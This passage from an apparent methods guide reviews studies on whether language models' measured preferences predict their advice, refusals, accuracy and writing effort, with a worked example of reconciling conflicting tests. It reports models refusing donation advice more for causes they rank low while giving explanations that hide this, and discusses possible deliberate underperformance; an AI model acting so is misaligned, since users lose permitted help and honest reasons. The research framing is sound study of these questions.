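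Jhaveri and colleagues reply that if training removes only the frustrated words, the words were never a sign of a wider state, but if it changes the words, the internal activity and the behaviour together, it has changed the state itself. They tested this by giving the original Gemma and five retrained versions the same conversation histories, so that a retrained model couldn't seem calmer just because its own earlier replies were calmer. All five retrained versions wrote less frustrated replies and had lower readings on both probes, so training had affected more than the tone of their writing. This answers the charge that the measures are empty, but only if "state" means a set of tendencies that change together. It doesn't show that the model feels frustrated.

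### The best reply to the sceptics

Ren and colleagues have stronger evidence of agreement than the correlation of 0.47. They optimised text and images to win forced choices, and called the results euphorics. The optimisation used only the models' choices, yet the euphorics also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive. If choices and ratings were independent, inputs optimised to win choices would probably exploit quirks of the choice question and leave the ratings unchanged. Choices and ratings both changed, which suggests they depend partly on the same thing.

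The text euphorics are weak evidence about what that thing is. One of them describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and freshly baked bread, which almost any reader would call pleasant. A model that did no more than recognise pleasant content would choose it, rate it highly and write a cheerful reply. The image euphorics look like noise to people, so the researchers can't have chosen them for their obvious appeal. But when asked what they saw, the models described kittens, smiley faces and a smiling woman holding a baby, so the images may also work by making the model register something pleasant.

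Williams's proposed "painkiller test" could help separate these explanations. A model would choose between buttons that directly increased, decreased or left alone the internal activity thought to represent pleasantness, with no pleasant words or pictures for it to recognise. If it kept returning to the button that increased the activity, that would be better evidence of a state it acts to maintain. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

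Ren and colleagues could also reply that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. A model that reliably acts as though it dislikes a task will avoid it, whether the model is in a negative state or playing a character. Williams accepts that role-play can cause as much damage as a genuine state, but argues that the two would respond differently to changes in the situation. If the preference belongs to a character, a new persona could remove it. This matters less for the company's agent, which always works under the same system prompt, than for a developer making claims about the underlying model.

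The evaluator can also apply the logic of the euphorics without looking inside the agent. She could add a sentence to every debugging task saying that the code will be deleted tomorrow, which should make the work less worthwhile, and then repeat the ratings, choices and breakpoint sessions. If only the ratings fall, they probably depend on something that has little influence on the agent's choices or effort. If all three measures fall by a similar proportion of their usual spread, they are more likely to have a common cause, though the new sentence might still affect each one separately.

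## Which measures predict what a system does

Measures can agree with one another and still not predict what a system does. To test this, researchers have to measure a preference, separately observe some other behaviour, and compare the two. Three studies from 2026 did this with language models, and their results range from almost perfect prediction to none.

### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models, identified only as A to E. To measure preferences, they asked each model which of two causes had "the most positive impact on the world". They asked about all 2,556 pairs of 72 causes five times each, in alternating order, and converted the choices into Elo scores. The models' direct rankings of 36 causes gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

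The behaviour came from separate conversations with simulated users. One user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two causes to give it to. Nothing in the prompt told the model to act on its own preferences, but the correlation between a cause's preference score and how often the model recommended it ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Another user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 causes, and the correlation between preference scores and the sums the model recommended ranged from 0.80 to 0.91.

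These correlations are less impressive than they look, because asking which cause does the most good is almost the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The prompts also shared a format: both named two causes, acknowledged that the matter was subjective and asked for only a name. The prompt about the larger sum told the model to give more to "more useful" causes. A model's pairwise preferences predicted its pairwise advice slightly better than they predicted its ranked list of causes. Switching from pairs to a list therefore seems to have changed the answers more than switching from impact to donations did, although the comparison is rough because the list covered only half of the causes.

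A model's view of which cause does the most good is partly a belief about the world, and the model may not be disposed to favour that cause in any other way. This distinction hardly matters for predicting the model's advice.

Refusals are a better test, because the preference questions didn't ask the models whether they would decline to answer. The researchers removed the statement of compliance they had used to prevent refusals, repeated the lottery question, and counted the attempts needed to get a recommendation. All five models refused more often when the choice involved causes they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When both causes ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

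The correlations use totals for each cause, which average over many questions. For individual questions, the preference scores of the two causes explained between 5% and 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. An operator could therefore predict which causes the system would refuse most often, but not whether it would refuse a particular request.

The models' explanations also depended on the cause. Models C, D and E told the user that the decision was personal in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of causes, and in 96% to 99% of those involving the highest-ranked quarter. They appealed to neutrality in more than 25% of refusals for the lowest-ranked group and 2% or less for the highest-ranked. A user who saw only one of these replies could not tell that the explanation was related to the model's ranking of the causes.

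### Accuracy and agentic tasks

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models work better for causes they prefer. A simulated user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage of text, and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named cause if the answer was right. The researchers ran 9,427 questions from the reading-comprehension benchmark BoolQ with each of the 72 causes.

Models B and C were more accurate when the prize would go to a cause they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Models A and E showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy. Model D tended to be less accurate for causes it preferred. Its correlation of −0.24 narrowly missed the threshold set in advance, but the same tendency passed that threshold on a second set of 3,270 questions.

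Even the clearest of these effects was tiny. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred causes and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, not how much one changes with the other, so a correlation of 0.64 can describe a difference that no user would notice. Reporting only the correlation would make the effect look far more important than it is.

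Refusals on the reading questions didn't follow preferences consistently either. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often for causes it ranked low (0.69), model D refused more often for causes it ranked high (−0.54), and model E showed no significant pattern. Preferences predicted refusals to give donation advice in all five models, but predicted refusals to answer reading questions only in model C.

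For longer tasks, the researchers gave the models a command line, Python and web search. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. The prompts promised donations to one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred causes. No model's success rate differed significantly between the two groups of causes on either benchmark.

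This is weak evidence that no difference exists. On GAIA, each model made 1,325 attempts for preferred causes and the same number for the others, so chance could easily produce a gap of two percentage points, more than three times the largest effect on reading comprehension. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. They also found no statistical evidence that preferences mattered less on the agentic tasks than on the reading questions. The results do make it unlikely that these models failed a large share of tasks because the tasks benefited less preferred causes.

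### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on writing quality, which can vary more than a yes-or-no answer. Their seven models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved, and political policies. The fitted utility scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

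The models then competed for the sponsor's funding by writing essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and by translating passages from Chinese. Three other language models judged pairs of entries for the same assignment in blind comparisons. In each pair, one entry was written for an outcome in the top third of the competing model's own ranking and the other for one in the bottom third.

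The high-ranked outcome had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Excluding those, the high-ranked outcome's average share of wins was 51.2%, with a margin of error from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average advantage of more than about four percentage points over an even split is unlikely.

A null result like this means little unless the same method can detect a real difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed the prompts in three other ways. They added an instruction to try as hard as possible, called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", or promised a harmful outcome instead of none. They also checked which measurable features of the text, such as length and vocabulary, shifted in the direction the judges tended to favour.

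| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | Text features that shifted in the favoured direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 40.7% |

Telling the models to try hard clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and all three exceptions were in translation. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of their comparisons. The researchers removed outright refusals first, so they don't explain the drop in quality.

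### Disbelief, ceilings and small stakes

One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and so had no reason to work harder for a prize they thought was imaginary. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion.

Neither point settles the matter. Developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so a model might write a weaker abstract whenever the prompt mentions something dangerous, even if it doesn't believe the money is real. Written reasoning is also limited evidence, because Zhou and Ackerman allowed it only in a follow-up with the essay task, where the promised outcomes still made no difference. To answer the objection properly, researchers would need a reward that the model can see itself receive, such as access to a task it prefers.

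There is a much stronger reply to another objection, that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for a children's hospital, the baseline they had also used to test the instruction to try hard. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of these comparisons, no better than chance. Entries written under the instruction easily beat the same baseline, so the models had room to improve.

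The objection does apply to some of the additional tests. Models scored similarly on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with high-ranked, low-ranked and no incentives (57.7%, 59.5% and 57.3%). But urging models to try hard didn't raise their scores either, so we can't conclude much about incentives from these results.

The instruction to try hard also has a weakness as a comparison. It made essays about 17 words longer on average and increased their use of rare words, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. A model can follow an instruction to write more ambitiously without otherwise being motivated. The comparison shows that the judges could detect a change in the writing, but it can't show that a model that wanted an outcome would write the same way.

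Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend toward larger effects as the gap in utility grew, which counts against another possible explanation, that the stakes were too small. When they sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the size of the gap, the high-ranked outcome's share of wins ranged from 46.9% to 57.3%. The highest share came from the group with the largest gaps. Ackerman attributes this to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse entries for the policies they ranked lowest, as they did for harmful outcomes. Elsewhere, even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

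Zhou and Ackerman accept that even higher stakes might have an effect. Utility scores reflect how consistent a model's choices are, so two outcomes at opposite ends of the scale might also both be worth very little effort to it. It would help if researchers first tested which outcomes a model will do extra work for, and then promised it those.

The prompts may have weakened the incentives in another way. They included instructions not to mention the competition or the sponsor and to "focus solely on the essay topic", or the equivalent for the other tasks. A model could reasonably interpret this as advice to ignore the promised outcome. The harmful outcomes still had an effect, so the models can't have ignored everything about the sponsor, but the instructions might have cancelled a weak incentive. The researchers also left out the most capable models available because of the cost.

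### Self-reported motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* seems to contradict these results. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation to do each of 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave similar answers when asked twice, with an average correlation of 0.88. Their ratings also depended heavily on the type of task. For example, they rated explaining code high and counting to a billion low.

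In separate conversations, each model had to choose one of two tasks and do it. The researchers stopped each reply once the model had chosen, without warning it beforehand. When a model made the same choice twice, the task it chose had an average rating about 12 points higher than the one it rejected. How well ratings predicted choices varied greatly between models. The fitted results imply that GPT-4o would choose a task it had rated ten points higher about 75% of the time, compared with about 55% for Llama 3.1 8B.

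The ratings also predicted performance, though less well. GPT-4o graded all the completed tasks on seven qualities, such as completeness and attention to detail. The average grade correlated at 0.33 with the rating the model had given beforehand, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in grades. Length, which the researchers treat as a sign of effort, correlated with the rating at 0.18.

Much of the link between ratings and performance may reflect ability rather than motivation. Some of the tasks were impossible for a language model, such as volunteering at an animal shelter, and others couldn't be finished within the limit of 1,000 tokens, such as counting to a billion. When models explained their low ratings, they often said that the task was tedious, unethical or beyond their abilities. A low rating can usefully predict that a model will do an impossible task badly, but it doesn't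 show that low motivation is the cause.

That explains how this study can find a link with performance when Zhou and Ackerman found none. This study compared different tasks, so anything that makes a task both unattractive and difficult will make ratings correlate with grades. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what would happen if the model did well. A model could rate writing metaphors higher than writing incident reports, and do it better, yet write no better metaphors when someone promises to save a thousand lives in return.

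The two studies got similar results where they used similar methods. *Motivation in Large Language Models* added short statements to the start of the prompts, including promises of money, threats of punishment, and warnings that the work was futile or meaningless. Statements meant to motivate the models reliably raised their ratings but had mixed effects on the quality of their work. The discouraging statements lowered quality in every model. One of them included the words "no point in trying hard", which are close to an instruction not to try hard, so its effect may be another case of models following instructions.

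The same statements had much larger effects on choices. Given two tasks, models chose the one with a promise of $1,000 attached 81% of the time on average, and chose a task described as futile only 12.5% of the time. Yet the promise of money didn't consistently improve the models' work.

### The three studies compared

The strength column gives correlations unless it says otherwise. The ranges cover the different models in a study.

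| Study | Measure | Behaviour predicted | Strength | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between causes | Advice on which of two causes to fund | 0.94 to 0.98 | Separate conversations, nearly the same question |
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between causes | Advice on dividing a sum | 0.80 to 0.91 | Separate conversations, related question |
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between causes | Refusals to give advice | 0.57 to 0.83 | Attempts needed to get an answer |
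| Slama and colleagues | Choices between causes | Accuracy on reading questions | −0.24 to 0.64, with differences under one percentage point | Same questions, different beneficiary |
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between causes | Success on agentic tasks | No effect found | Same tasks, different beneficiary, low statistical power |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices between outcomes | Quality of writing | 51.2% of wins, where chance is 50% | Same assignment, different promised outcome |
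| *Motivation in Large Language Models* | Rating of a task | Choice between tasks | Chosen task rated about 12 points higher | Separate conversations, different tasks |
| *Motivation in Large Language Models* | Rating of a task | Graded quality of work | 0.33 on average | Separate conversations, different tasks |

### Whether similarity to the test explains the pattern

The table suggests that a measure predicts behaviour best when it resembles the test. Choices between causes predict advice about causes, and ratings of tasks predict choices between tasks, but neither is a good predictor of how well a model works. The results from Slama and colleagues fit this reading particularly well, because the same preference scores were used throughout and the correlations fell as the behaviour became less like the original question.

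Noise could explain some of that decline. A model's recommendations differed greatly between causes, but its accuracy hardly changed, and such small differences are hard to predict. But noise can't easily explain the null result for writing, because other changes to the prompt had clear effects with the same judges and assignments.

Measured preferences may be better at predicting what a model decides to do than how well it does it. This would fit the money-sending experiment in *Value Leakage*, where stated liking predicted the number of attempts, even though that number is usually considered a measure of effort. After each failed attempt, the model had to decide whether to try again or give up. Persistence of this kind is closer to a series of choices than to the quality of an essay, where the model never separately decides how good each sentence should be. Refusals also involve a decision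 about whether to go ahead.

Even that isn't true of every decision. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared two ways of predicting how models behave in social dilemmas, games in which a player's interest conflicts with others'. They gave models 24 personas, such as one concerned about the environment. They then used 15 instruments based on established economic tests to measure how much each persona cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

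Preferences from these instruments didn't consistently predict what the language models did in three games about sharing costs and resources. A statistical model fitted to a language model's behaviour in one game had some success in predicting its behaviour in the others. The instruments also involved choices, so a measure based on choices doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the games. Abels and colleagues point out that the usual instruments isolate one consideration at a time, whereas a game makes several compete and its result depends on what other players do. A model that favours the environment when nothing else is at stake may favour its own payoff when the two conflict.

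The fitted models describe preferences and also decision-making habits, such as repeating the last action and looking only one round ahead. If these habits are similar across games, they could account for some of the success in predicting behavior in one game from behavior in another. A stable habit is as useful as a stable preference to an evaluator who only wants a prediction, but it is less useful for supporting a claim about what the system values.

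The earlier findings are broadly consistent with this idea. Tagliabue and Dung found that models' stated preferences matched what they read mainly when reading was free, and Mahajan and colleagues found that abstract priorities poorly predicted decisions in specific dilemmas. In both cases, the measure predicted choices less well when a decision involved a new consideration.

### Whether training hides the preferences

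Slama and colleagues suggest instead that training for helpfulness may push models to do well no matter who benefits. Preferences would then appear in advice about which causes to support, where developers haven't trained the model to give a particular answer, but not in tasks with a clear standard of success. If so, how well a test predicts behavior depends less on how closely the task resembles the test than on how much freedom training has left the model.

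The writing experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation. The models could write better when told to, so training hadn't fixed the quality of their work at its highest level, yet the promised outcomes didn't improve it. But training could also teach a model to adjust its effort only in response to instructions, which would produce the same result.

Researchers could test the two explanations on behaviour where their predictions differ. One candidate is a minor stylistic choice that developers probably don't train for, such as how many optional examples a model adds to an answer. This is unlike a forced choice, but it leaves the model a lot of freedom. If models add more examples on subjects they prefer, after adjusting for how many each subject needs, that would support the explanation based on training.

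The answer matters for safety because, if training suppresses the influence of preferences, that influence might reappear where the training is weaker. If the preferences are only associations that show up when someone asks a similar question, they are less likely to lead a model to underperform deliberately. Slama and colleagues consider both possibilities and can't decide between them, partly because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and so tested immediate responses more than any deliberate strategy.

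Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate behaviour. This is a reasonable inference about effort on writing tasks, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about decisions. Models favour some nationalities over others in some choices, and an agent that allocates disaster relief between countries would face very similar ones. It could do serious harm by favouring some countries, even if it worked no harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

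### What this means for the company's agent

Wang and colleagues mention two ways a model's preferences could matter in ordinary use. The model may steer a conversation towards tasks it prefers, or it may work less hard on the others. On the evidence so far, the company has more reason to expect something like steering than reduced effort. Its evaluator can use her choice test as a provisional guide to the order in which the agent does its work, especially in the queue without set-up steps, which is most like the test.

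To predict how carefully the agent will sort the customer records, she has to check the sorted lists for mistakes rather than rely on any of her tests. She could also use the instruction to try hard from Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Suppose the agent normally makes mistakes in 8% of lists, but in only 2% when told to take particular care, while its success at debugging is the same either way. Then it can evidently sort more carefully than it usually does. This wouldn't prove that it dislikes sorting, since it might take a routine request as a sign that speed matters more than accuracy. But the company would know where an extra instruction is worth adding.

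### The missing comparison with breakpoints

None of these studies shows whether a breakpoint would predict behaviour better than a rating or a choice. No progressive ratio test of a language model has been published, so nobody appears to have compared breakpoints with the other measures on the same later behaviour. The animal experiments can't answer the question either, because a measure that predicts choices poorly may still predict persistence well.

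If measures predict behavior best in situations similar to their tests, breakpoints should be most predictive when an agent has to keep working to reach a task and is free to stop. For example, they might predict whether the agent completes all 20 set-up steps or hands the task back halfway. They should be less predictive when two tasks are available immediately.

We can't use the existing studies to rank the other instruments either, because they differ in their models, options and target behaviours. The correlations of 0.94 or more for donation advice and 0.33 for graded work don't show that choices are a better measure than ratings, because they come from very different prediction problems. Choices did no better than chance at predicting the quality of writing.

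A fair comparison would apply every measure to the same system and options, use about the same amount of data for each, and test the predictions on behaviour that wasn't used to design the measures. It should also include a simple baseline, such as the average preferences of several other models. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this baseline could be hard to beat. A measure that can't beat it may still give correct predictions, but it has revealed nothing specific to the system being tested.

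The company's evaluator can make part of this comparison herself, because she has written down a prediction from each of her three instruments for the same 200 queues of each version. She can learn which prediction was right for this agent, but not which instrument is better in general, because with only three kinds of task, one success could easily be luck.

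## Working through a disagreement, step by step

The evaluator has ratings and breakpoints that rank debugging (D) first, and choices that rank metaphors (W) first. She also has 400 recorded queues whose results she hasn't seen. She should find out why the tests disagree before she looks at those results, because otherwise she would be tempted to accept whichever explanation fitted them. Steps 1 and 2 reuse her existing data, steps 3 to 5 need new trials, and step 6 uses the queues, which can serve as an unseen test only once.

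### Step 1: Is the disagreement larger than sampling error?

Researchers often summarise the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between an option's two ranks, n is the number of options and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The ratings and the choices rank metaphors and debugging in opposite order but give sorting (S) the same rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.5. This is weak evidence of even moderate agreement, because three of the six possible orders of three options give a correlation of 0.5 or more, and two unrelated tests would therefore reach that level half the time. Without sorting, the correlation is −1.

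For longer lists, an approximate 95% interval around an observed correlation r is:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a cancer-imaging study, uses this formula for Spearman's correlation. The artanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the errors are roughly normal, and tanh converts the result back to a correlation. The formula divides by zero when there are three options, so the table shows the interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 for longer lists.

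| Number of options | 95% interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 15 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 120 | 0.35 to 0.62 |

The interval widths for short lists are rough estimates, but simulations also produce very wide intervals. In *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015), samples of ten pairs with a true correlation of 0.5 or less mostly gave intervals more than 1 wide, which is over half the full range of −1 to 1.

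Ties in the data can also keep Spearman's correlation well below 1 even when the two measures agree as closely as they can, as Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) point out in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*. They favour Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs. But gamma can reach 1 when only a few pairs are untied, so an evaluator who uses it should also report how many pairs were tied.

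These intervals affect how much to read into published results. In *Mind the Gap*, letting Llama 3.1 405B give neutral answers to abstract questions raised the correlation between its stated and revealed rankings of 16 values from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The formula gives overlapping intervals of −0.33 to 0.63 and 0.31 to 0.89, so Llama's result alone would be weak evidence of a real change. But the overlap doesn't rule one out, particularly as both correlations use the same revealed ranking, and the correlation also rose in many other models.

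A correlation can also depend heavily on a few cases, and recalculating it with each case left out in turn shows whether it does. When Wang and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more averse to tedium, they left out one model family at a time. Without the Gemini models, the ordinary correlation was still 0.49, but the rank correlation of 0.40 could have been due to chance.

The evaluator in the example cares about three particular kinds of work, not a sample from a longer list. She should therefore check whether each test's gap between debugging and metaphors is larger than its own noise:

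- **Ratings:** debugging leads by 1.5 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.0.
- **Choices:** metaphors win 65% of the time, with an interval of 53% to 76% when she resamples the 25 pairs of tasks.
- **Breakpoints:** the median is 40 for debugging (32 to 50) and 12 for metaphors (9 to 15). For 30 sessions, the 10th and 21st values in order of size give roughly a 95% interval for the median.

All three gaps are certain enough to trust, so she has a real disagreement to explain. If one had been too uncertain, more trials would have helped. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that scoring each system on more summaries narrowed the confidence intervals around correlations between rankings.

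### Step 2: Is it a scoring fault?

Mistakes in scoring can look like differences in preference, and they are cheap to check.

| Fault | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed scale | One test has strong negative correlations with the others | Score invented answers from an imaginary agent with known preferences |
| Position bias | Win rates depend on which option comes first | Calculate the win rates separately for each order |
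| Constant answers | Nearly every raw answer is the same | Count the distinct answers before rescaling them |
| Dropped refusals | Some options have far fewer valid answers than others | Score the refusals in two ways and compare the rankings |

It is easy to reverse a scale by mistake. Hung checked the direction of every score before collecting data and found one reversed set of labels, in the exchange-rate question. Hung had also decided in advance not to report a possible sign error as a disagreement between instruments. This rule is sensible because a reversed scale produces a large result that looks interesting.

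Rescaling makes nearly constant answers more misleading. If an agent rates almost every task 8, the few ratings of 7 and 9 may be noise. Stretching the ratings to match the spread of scores on the other tests makes that noise look like a ranking.

Slama and colleagues show how to handle refusals. When a model still hadn't recommended a cause after 100 attempts, they counted it as 101 attempts, then repeated the analysis without those cases. They had to exclude Model D from the second analysis because 37% of its data had reached the limit, but the other four models still refused more often for causes they ranked low. If the two methods had given different rankings, the result would have depended on an arbitrary choice of scoring.

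In the example, scoring doesn't explain the disagreement. The agent's ratings vary, and it refused none of the choice trials. It leans towards whichever task comes first, but after she allows for this, it still chooses metaphors over debugging about 67% of the time.

### Step 3: Did the tests concern the same option, context and beneficiary?

Two tests may disagree because they use the same label, such as "debugging", for different situations. To check for this, the evaluator can copy the description from one test into the other and rerun the edited test. If the disagreement shrinks, the difference in descriptions probably caused at least part of it.

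Her prompts did differ: the rating question mentioned neither the queue nor a colleague, the choice question mentioned the queue, and the breakpoint prompt told the agent that nobody needed the conversions. She adds the same two sentences to all three, saying that the task comes from the company's queue and that a colleague will use the result. The mean ratings become 8.3 for debugging and 7.2 for metaphors, the agent chooses metaphors 63 times in 100, and the median breakpoints stay at 40 and 12. The order within each test is unchanged, so she moves on.

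If the new sentences had reversed one of the rankings, she would have kept the version closest to the agent's real work. Instruments can disagree even when their descriptions match, as they did when Hung kept the deployment context and the subject of each outcome the same throughout.

### Step 4: Did the tests sample different prices?

If price is the cause, the order should reverse within a single test as the price of both options rises. The fixed-price offers suggested this, because the agent's demand curves for metaphors and debugging cross. But those offers covered one task at a time, so the evaluator now runs the choice test with conversions added. The table gives the agent's choices in 100 trials at each price.

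| Conversions required for either task | Metaphors (W) | Debugging (D) | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 34 | 2 |
| 12 | 38 | 44 | 18 |
| 20 | 16 | 58 | 26 |

The agent prefers metaphors when they require almost no work and debugging when both tasks require a lot. At 20 conversions, it picks metaphors about as often as it accepted them when they were the only task on offer, so she sees no sign that offering both tasks changed its behaviour. The difference in the amount of work required is enough to explain why the choices and breakpoints disagreed.

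Before she opens the queues, she records a fourth prediction. She predicts metaphors for the queue without set-up steps, based on the original choice test, and debugging for the queue with 20 set-up steps, based on the choices at 20 conversions. The debugging prediction assumes that a set-up step deters the agent about as much as a conversion, which she hasn't tested.

### Step 5: Is something else driving one of the results?

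If an agent avoids a task because it expects to fail, its choices should follow its estimated chances of success, and the preference should weaken among tasks with equal chances. Slama and colleagues similarly checked whether difficulty explained why models refused to answer reading questions. The models they checked refused slightly more often on questions that were harder to begin with, but the strongest correlation between refusals and accuracy was only −0.09, so difficulty was unlikely to be the main cause.

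If the agent is being obedient, the result changes with the instruction but not with the reward. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment fits this pattern, since telling models to try hard improved their work and promising them a preferred outcome did not. The evaluator can test for obedience by changing the instruction while keeping the reward the same. If the agent has a habit of finishing, its breakpoint is high even for a reward it has no reason to want, which is why the evaluator included the random letters.

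In the example, the agent estimates its chance of success at 91% for debugging and 92% for metaphors. When the researcher adds "The company would rather you stopped early", the median breakpoints fall to 32 for debugging and 9 for metaphors, so debugging still ranks higher. The random-letter sessions had already ruled out habit as the main cause.

Even if she had found one of these causes, she should have corrected for it only if it wouldn't also affect the agent's choices in the queue. An agent that avoids debugging because it expects to fail will probably avoid it in the queue too, so correcting for that expectation would make her prediction worse.

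### Step 6: Which measure predicts the target behaviour?

The final check has to use the behaviour itself, because more data of the same kind as the test can give false reassurance. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's utility scores predicted held-out choices well but not the quality of the models' writing.

The evaluator now opens the 200 queues of each version.

| Task started first | No set-up steps | 20 set-up steps |
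|---|---|---|
| Metaphors (W) | 124 (62%) | 44 (22%) |
| Debugging (D) | 58 (29%) | 142 (71%) |
| Sorting (S) | 14 (7%) | 4 (2%) |
| None | 4 (2%) | 10 (5%) |

Without set-up steps, the agent starts with metaphors in 62% of queues (95% interval, 55% to 68%). With 20 set-up steps, it starts with debugging in 71% of queues (95% interval, 64% to 77%).

She also needs an interval for the gap between the two leading tasks. If their shares are p₁ and p₂, its standard error is:

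√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Without set-up steps, the standard error is √((0.62 + 0.29 − 0.33²)/200), or 0.063. Metaphors lead by 33 points, with an interval of 21 to 45. With set-up steps, debugging leads by 49 points, with an interval of 37 to 61. Both intervals are above her 15-point limit for a tie.

The next table shows how often each measure correctly predicted the first task. It includes an average of the three original rankings, in which debugging has a mean rank of 1.33, metaphors 1.67 and sorting 3.

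| Basis of the prediction | No set-up steps | 20 set-up steps | All 400 queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 29% | 71% | 50% |
| Breakpoints | 29% | 71% | 50% |
| Original choices | 62% | 22% | 42% |
| Average of the three rankings | 29% | 71% | 50% |
| Choices at the matching cost | 62% | 71% | 66.5% |

The average puts debugging first for both versions, so it is wrong about the queue without set-up steps. It also doesn't show that the order depends on how much work comes first. The overall figures would mislead the reader further by making the original choice test look like the poorest of the three measures, although it was the only one that correctly predicted the first version.

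The average also depends on how many tests of each kind she ran. If she had added a second choice test with slightly different wording and got the same ranking, metaphors and debugging would have tied at 1.5, even though the agent's preferences would have been the same.

The ratings' correct prediction for the queue with set-up steps is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The rating question didn't mention extra work, and with only two likely favourites, a guess would be right half the time. The breakpoints' prediction is better evidence because that test required work before each task, but one correct prediction is still little evidence. New queues with five and ten set-up steps would be a stronger test. If the extra work explains the choices, debugging's share should rise steadily with the number of steps.

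With more options, she could compare whole rankings instead of just the top-ranked options. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) does this for business ventures. It correlates each evaluator's predicted ranking of the ventures with the actual ranking, then resamples the ventures to test whether one evaluator predicted better than another.

### When to combine measures and when to keep them apart

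Averaging is useful when the measures cover the same behaviour and the same trade-off, and differ mainly because of noise. For example, the evaluator could reasonably average five wordings of the original choice question into one score. If she wants to combine different kinds of test, she should choose the weights using some of the queues and test the combined score on the rest. She should use the combined score only if it predicts the results on those queues better than the best single measure does.

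She should report measures separately when they predict different things, as the original choices and the breakpoints do here. She should also do this when she doesn't know why they disagree, because an average would hide the disagreement. Hung recommends naming the instrument in any claim about a model's preference, and repeating the result with other instruments before anyone acts on it. Naming the instrument takes one clause and should be routine, but repeating the result with enough instruments is much harder. Hung estimates that it would take about 38 instruments to measure dependably how a model's preferences differ from those of other models.

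Sometimes the right conclusion is that the agent has no settled preference. This conclusion fits when the agent's ranking changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the options or a small change of wording, or when the agent mostly gives neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* recommends that researchers account for neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

The company's agent ranks metaphors and debugging in a predictable order once the amount of preparatory work is known, so its changing preference doesn't mean it is undecided. At 12 conversions, however, debugging led by only six points, with an interval from −12 to 24. The evaluator should report this as a tie at 12 conversions. She should also give the number of trials, because the interval is too wide to establish that the agent is indifferent.

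### When the purpose is welfare

Someone concerned with the agent's welfare can follow steps 1 to 5, but no behaviour can serve as the final check. The queues show only which task the agent starts under each set of conditions, not which kind of work is better for it or whether anything is good or bad for it at all.

Step 5 also becomes stricter for a welfare researcher. A habit of finishing tasks may have nothing to do with the agent's welfare, so the researcher has to separate it from the preference even when this makes the prediction less accurate.

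Without a final check, researchers must rely more on agreement between different kinds of measure. In *new experimental paper on llm welfare*, a forum post about their study, Tagliabue and Dung describe "a notable degree of mutual support" between stated preferences and behaviour. They suggest that preference satisfaction could in principle serve as a measurable proxy for welfare in some current systems. Agreement makes it less likely that a preference comes from a single prompt, but inferring welfare from preferences still requires a theory of what makes a life go well.

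Researchers could instead start with a theory of what makes a being matter morally for its own sake (moral patienthood) and look for the theory's indicators in AI systems. *AI welfare research needs basic science*, a post by participants in the MATS research programme, argues that this approach has its own problems and that the field needs more basic empirical work.

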